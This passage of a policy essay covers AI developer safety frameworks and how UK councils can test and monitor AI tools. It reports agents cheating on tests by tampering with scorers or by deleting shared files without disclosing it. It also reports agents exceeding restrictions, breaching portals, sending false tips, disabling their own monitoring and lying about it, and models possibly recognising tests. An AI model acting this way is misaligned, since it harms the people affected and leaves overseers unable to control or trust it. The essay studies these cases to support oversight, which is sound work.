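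OpenAI's April 2025 revision went in a similar direction. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but Fortune reported that it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second makes OpenAI's caution depend on its rivals'. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as stricter about reducing risks. A critique posted at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the new structure was more sensible and welcomed its attention to models used inside the company. But it said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that the safeguards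 work.

Other changes have tightened the rules. Since April 2026 Anthropic's trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes goals with deadlines. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. In October it announced that an automated system had achieved this. A goal with a deadline is easier to check than a promise to be careful, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

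The company has also admitted to several minor breaches in the first year of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one set of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some of its tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged the risk low, and responded by tracking the gaps and making the policy more flexible. The revised policy of October 2024 extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

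Outsiders can now see more than they could under the first policies. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to its employees'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to require such evaluators across the industry. Staff are another check, since they know what a published report left out. Anthropic's policy lets them report breaches anonymously and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

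David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports reported that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. His resignation does not prove that any particular report was wrong, but readers depend on the people who write the reports, so a complaint from the person in charge deserves more attention than one from a competitor.

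Amodei's November essay also showed Anthropic going further than its written policy required. He announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The pause could cost Anthropic a lot of money, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than another policy revision. But Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough, so it can end the pause at its own discretion.

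The training delay may also achieve little by itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose modeling suggested that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. For a council, the pause may mean that the supplier's next upgrade arrives later than planned.

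### The developers' case for flexible standards

Anthropic's main argument for flexible standards is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build better safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The careful company would also lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic said in its policy that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

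Amodei adds that a company can make its competitors safer by example. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few did, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. This only works if talented people want to join the company, so he thinks it works best for one at the front of the field.

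There are also technical reasons for flexibility. Anthropic found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also came to see fixed lists of safeguards as too rigid. A company that had to follow a two-year-old list might spend its effort protecting against attacks that nobody uses any more.

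The technical argument is persuasive about methods. English judges similarly let an authority choose its own inquiries, because they cannot foresee what every decision will need, but the authority knows that a judge may later examine its choice. Under a voluntary framework, the company chooses the test, interprets the result and decides whether to change the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition of the AI research threshold in April and July 2026, and announced in November that it had met the threshold. The revisions may well have been improvements, since the concept is hard to define, but an outsider cannot easily tell an improvement from a change that suits the company.

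The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss but also more difficult to apply fairly. A company has to judge how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are, often with little information and a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic accepts that the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. The argument also does not apply to deployers, since a council could hardly justify not checking a tool because a neighbouring council had bought a worse one.

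### Agents that cheat

The most useful safety results for a deployer show how models behave during ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

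*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

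Suppose a council asks an agent to clear a backlog of letters reporting changes in claimants' income. An agent inclined to cheat might mark the letters as processed without updating the claims, and the council's statistics would show the backlog shrinking. The officers would find out only when claimants complained about wrong payments.

The tracker also shows why a deployer needs results for the exact model in its product. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a supplier says only that its assistant "runs on Gemini", the deployer can't tell which model's results apply.

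An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how a model's cheating is distributed. A model would score 8% if it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of runs of every scenario. The first model might be safe for a council whose work resembled neither of the two scenarios where it cheated, while the second would need checking everywhere. A buyer should therefore look at the results for each scenario, if it can get them, and pick out the scenarios closest to its own use.

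A report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) treats low-stakes cheating as a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher. That is a sensible reason for caution, but a council can test its agent more directly. It could give the agent a few tasks it cannot properly complete, such as calculating a claimant's income from a file with a missing payslip. An agent that invents a figure instead of reporting the gap has failed, whatever its score on the tracker. The council should run these trials on copies of its files and give the live agent no power to delete records or close claims.

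Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a low rate of cheating could partly reflect good behaviour under observation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model might still notice that a scenario is artificial. Even if a trial used a council's own files, an agent might recognise it as a test if every fifth file contained an obvious trap.

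## Monitoring after deployment, and how much checking deployers do

A good trial result goes out of date, partly because the caseload changes, even if the model did not detect that it was being tested. Benefit fraud has fallen from a peak of 3.0% in 2021/22 to 2.2%, according to a DWP answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Suppose the share of fraudulent claims in a council's caseload also fell from 3.0% to 2.2%. If the council's tool catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent would drop from 33% to 26% without any change to the software.

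The law can change too. A homelessness tool that had perfectly learned the old test of vulnerability became unsuitable as soon as the Supreme Court decided *Hotak* in May 2015. Developers also replace their models, sometimes every few months.

Changes in how staff use a tool are harder to detect than changes in the tool itself, because testing the software alone doesn't reveal them. In the first weeks, officers may read the whole file and then the AI summary, but six months later many may read only the summary. If the tool leaves an important document out of 4% of summaries and officers catch half of these omissions, they make 2% of decisions without an important document. If they later catch only a quarter, the figure rises to 3%.

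### A monitoring plan

Suppose a council uses an assistant to summarise 2,000 benefit files a month, and in its trial the assistant left out an important document 4% of the time. The council first needs a log that records, for each file, the model version and settings, the input documents, the summary, the officer's decision and the result of any appeal. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors came from a model update or from normal monthly variation. The log should be stored where the assistant cannot alter it.

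Each month, the council should pick 100 of the 2,000 files at random, regardless of what the tool or the officer concluded. An experienced reviewer should read the full file and list the documents that matter before opening the summary. A reviewer who starts with the summary is more likely to overlook whatever it omits.

The council also needs error rates for different groups, which take longer to estimate. A group that makes up 5% of claimants will supply about five of the 100 files each month, or 60 in a year. The council could add 40 files from that group each month and give the group's files less weight when it works out the overall rate.

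A tool used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows why groups need their own samples. It matches claimants' descriptions of their medical conditions to a standard list. According to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, the version used from 2020 to 2024 found the right match only 35% of the time, and staff had to correct the rest. The department says a newer model is 87% accurate. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* objects that this figure comes from only 360 cases, when the tool has processed more than 780,000 since 2020.

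If the 360 cases were a random sample, the tool's true overall accuracy is probably between 83% and 90%, however many cases it has processed. But a group that makes up 5% of claimants would have only about 18 cases in the sample. If the tool got 16 of them right, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99%.

The council should set a limit that triggers action before launch, because a manager who has come to depend on the tool will find reasons to excuse a bad month. Suppose the council decides to investigate whenever the monthly sample contains nine or more omissions. If the true rate stays at 4%, the chance of a false alarm is 2% in any month and about 20% over a year. If the rate rises to 10%, the council has a 68% chance of noticing in the first month and a 90% chance within two. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

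Someone must have the power to switch the tool off without the supplier's consent. Essex Police used such a power when it paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force did this before the regulator's audit.

The power is of little use if the council has no other way to do the work. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, about software that assesses fraud risk in requests for early benefit payments, DWP says that demanding evidence from everyone would be inefficient and add steps for honest claimants. A council that cuts staff because the tool works faster could face a similar problem, so it should keep enough trained officers to handle at least the urgent files.

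### What flagged and appealed cases leave out

The claims a tool flags for officers to examine don't show how many wrong claims it misses, so a council that relies on them to avoid the expense of random samples may not notice when the tool gets worse. Suppose a council receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are wrong. The tool flags 650, and officers find that 160 of them, about 25%, are wrong. After an update, the tool flags only 325, of which 80 are wrong. The share is still about 25%, but the tool now misses 120 wrong claims a year instead of 40.

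After the update, the tool misses 120 wrong claims instead of 40. Nobody sees them, because officers don't fully check claims that the tool doesn't flag. The update looks like an improvement because the share of justified flags is still 25% and the officers have half as much work. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would contain about four wrong ones before the update and about 12 after it.

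Appeals can mislead in a different way, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others. In this example, a council refuses 500 claims from each of two groups, and every wrongly refused person who appeals wins.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 25 of 500 (5%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 40% | 8% |
| Successful appeals | 10 | 6 |
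| Wrong refusals expected in a random sample of 200 | 10 | 30 |

A council that counted only successful appeals would put its error rate at 1.6%, when the true rate is 10%. It would also conclude that group A was treated worse, though people in group B may have less access to advice or may not know that they can appeal. Appeals are still worth studying because a successful one often shows exactly what went wrong, but the council cannot use them to measure how often errors happen.

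### When the law requires a new inquiry

English courts have yet to decide how long an authority can rely on a test of an AI tool. Each refusal is a separate decision, and a court looks at what the authority knew at the time. A test from January therefore supports a refusal in October only if a reasonable authority could think the result still applied. The rationality standard gives authorities some latitude, so an authority would not have to repeat the test merely because nine months had passed.

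Old evidence is much harder to defend once there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as notice of a new model or a jump in successful appeals. *Ewert* supports this by analogy, because the Canadian prison service had ignored such doubts for years, but the case was decided under a statute about accuracy.

Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires an organisation to review, where necessary, whether its use of data follows its impact assessment, at least when the risk changes. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a deployer must update its assessment if it considers any part out of date, so the update depends on the deployer noticing. The equality duty also continues for as long as the authority uses the tool. Caputo's proposal would go further by requiring public notice when the model changes materially.

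A silent update is the hardest case. Suppose the supplier of the summary assistant replaces the model on 1 May without telling the council, and the share of summaries with an important omission rises from 4% to 10%. The council finds out on 1 September, after processing 8,000 files in those four months. About 800 of the summaries have an important omission, instead of the expected 320.

The update does not affect the council's position on decisions made before 1 May. If the council carries on after 1 September without a new test, it will be relying on evidence about a product it no longer uses, which would be hard to justify for anything important.

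For decisions in between, the council can say that it had no reason to ask. A claimant would have to show that the council should have known about the update. The claimant might point out that the contract did not require notice of changes, or that nobody recorded the version number even though it was on every output. A monthly sample would also very probably have exposed the problem by the end of June.

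If officers used the summaries only to decide which file to open first, a court might well accept that a reasonable council could have trusted its supplier. A court is less likely to accept this if officers routinely refused claims based on the summaries. The claimant would also have to overcome the rule against granting a remedy where the outcome would "highly likely" have been much the same anyway. A claimant has a far better case if the summary omitted a decisive doctor's letter than if it omitted a duplicate payslip.

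The council would also have to decide what to do about the 8,000 files. It would need its log to identify the people affected, and could also use it to find the refusals and check those first. Whether it must reopen a closed decision depends largely on the rules for the particular benefit.

### Live systems under observation

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A limited live test is a sensible way to introduce such a model if staff also review some randomly chosen claims, without knowing which claims the model picked. Otherwise the department will learn how often the model's choices were right but not what it missed.

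Four weeks before that report, the department answered a question from Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP. He had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed between people with different protected characteristics. The minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of those rates.

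The reply is consistent with the test if choosing a claim for review does not count as a direct fraud referral. But honest claimants still have to go through the review, so the rates Spencer asked for would be just as useful for reviews as for fraud investigations.

The department has published more about its older model, which flags risky requests for advances. DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis* examines the model's effects on groups with protected characteristics between April 2024 and March 2025. It was published in July 2025, so the public might not have learned of a problem that began in April 2024 until 15 months later. Publishing annually helps with accountability, but the department needs to check its own figures much more often.

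A model identifies high-risk benefit advances about three times as well as a control group, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. Good monitoring requires a comparison group, but the ratio means little without the underlying rates. For example, if 4% of requests in the control group and 12% of flagged requests were fraudulent, the model would be three times better than the control group but still wrong about 88% of the requests it flagged.

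Outside auditors can see records that are not public. In November 2026 the ICO made 29 recommendations after auditing the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO had already made 107 recommendations across five other forces, an average of about 21 each. The five forces accepted all 107 at least in part.

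The number of recommendations is a poor measure of how well a force is doing, because the 107 recommendations covered good practice as well as compliance, and counting them gives a serious failing the same weight as an untidy document. An audit also checks something different from the laboratory test that the Metropolitan Police had commissioned, since software can perform well in a laboratory while a force keeps poor records of how its officers use it.

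AI agents are harder to monitor because they act as well as advise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and less serious than those of incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

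Detection was slow in at least one case. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These delays include both the time taken to notice the incidents and the time taken to report them, so they only roughly indicate how well the companies were monitoring.

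In October OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A deployer therefore should not let an agent change its own monitoring, and should not accept the agent's account of what it did as proof.

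Random samples are also likely to miss rare, serious actions. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of including it. A council should block an agent from deleting records, and should set up immediate alerts for any attempt to reach an unapproved website. It still needs full logs, because it cannot anticipate every kind of mistake. After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic was able to review more than 141,000 records from its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

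### Surveys and registers

The best recent figures on how organisations monitor AI come from finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate the industry, collected responses from 196 firms. Regularly checking a system takes much more work than writing a policy, and fewer firms reported doing it. Of those that completed the full survey, 94% had a company-wide AI policy or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

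These firms also depend heavily on suppliers, which provided 39% of all the AI systems reported and 53% of those that firms considered highly important to their business. The 53% compares with 35% in 2024, although the regulators warn that the two surveys covered different firms. About a third of firms said that limited transparency held back their use of outside systems. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely.

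These surveys rely on firms' own reports, and a firm that says it monitors a system might mean anything from a daily check of error rates to an annual meeting. Only 105 of the 196 firms answered the full questionnaire. If firms with better controls were more willing to complete it, the true share that monitors its systems is below half. Banks also have money, specialist staff and demanding regulators, so small councils are unlikely to do better.

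Public registers contain even less about testing. Estonia, a leader in digital government, publishes a register of public-sector AI. A spring 2026 review of 96 records gave each record one point for signs of each of four subjects covered by the EU AI Act: data quality, logs, information for deployers and human oversight. The average score was 0.84 out of four. The register describes projects and was not designed to prove compliance, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. A second human coder has not yet checked the scores.

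Holli Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, found no public evaluation for 38 of 45 tools in the justice system. The American inventory of federal AI has similar gaps. A police force or ministry may still have evaluated its tools thoroughly without publishing the results. The Home Office, for example, held the National Physical Laboratory's findings of bias for more than a year and a half before the public saw them.

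An unpublished test can still satisfy the duty of sufficient inquiry, which requires an authority to inform itself but does not require it to inform the public. If someone challenges a decision, the authority can show the test to the court, and its duty of candour may require it to disclose a bad result as well as a good one. But a person deciding whether to bring a claim cannot tell whether the tool did well in an unpublished test or was never checked.
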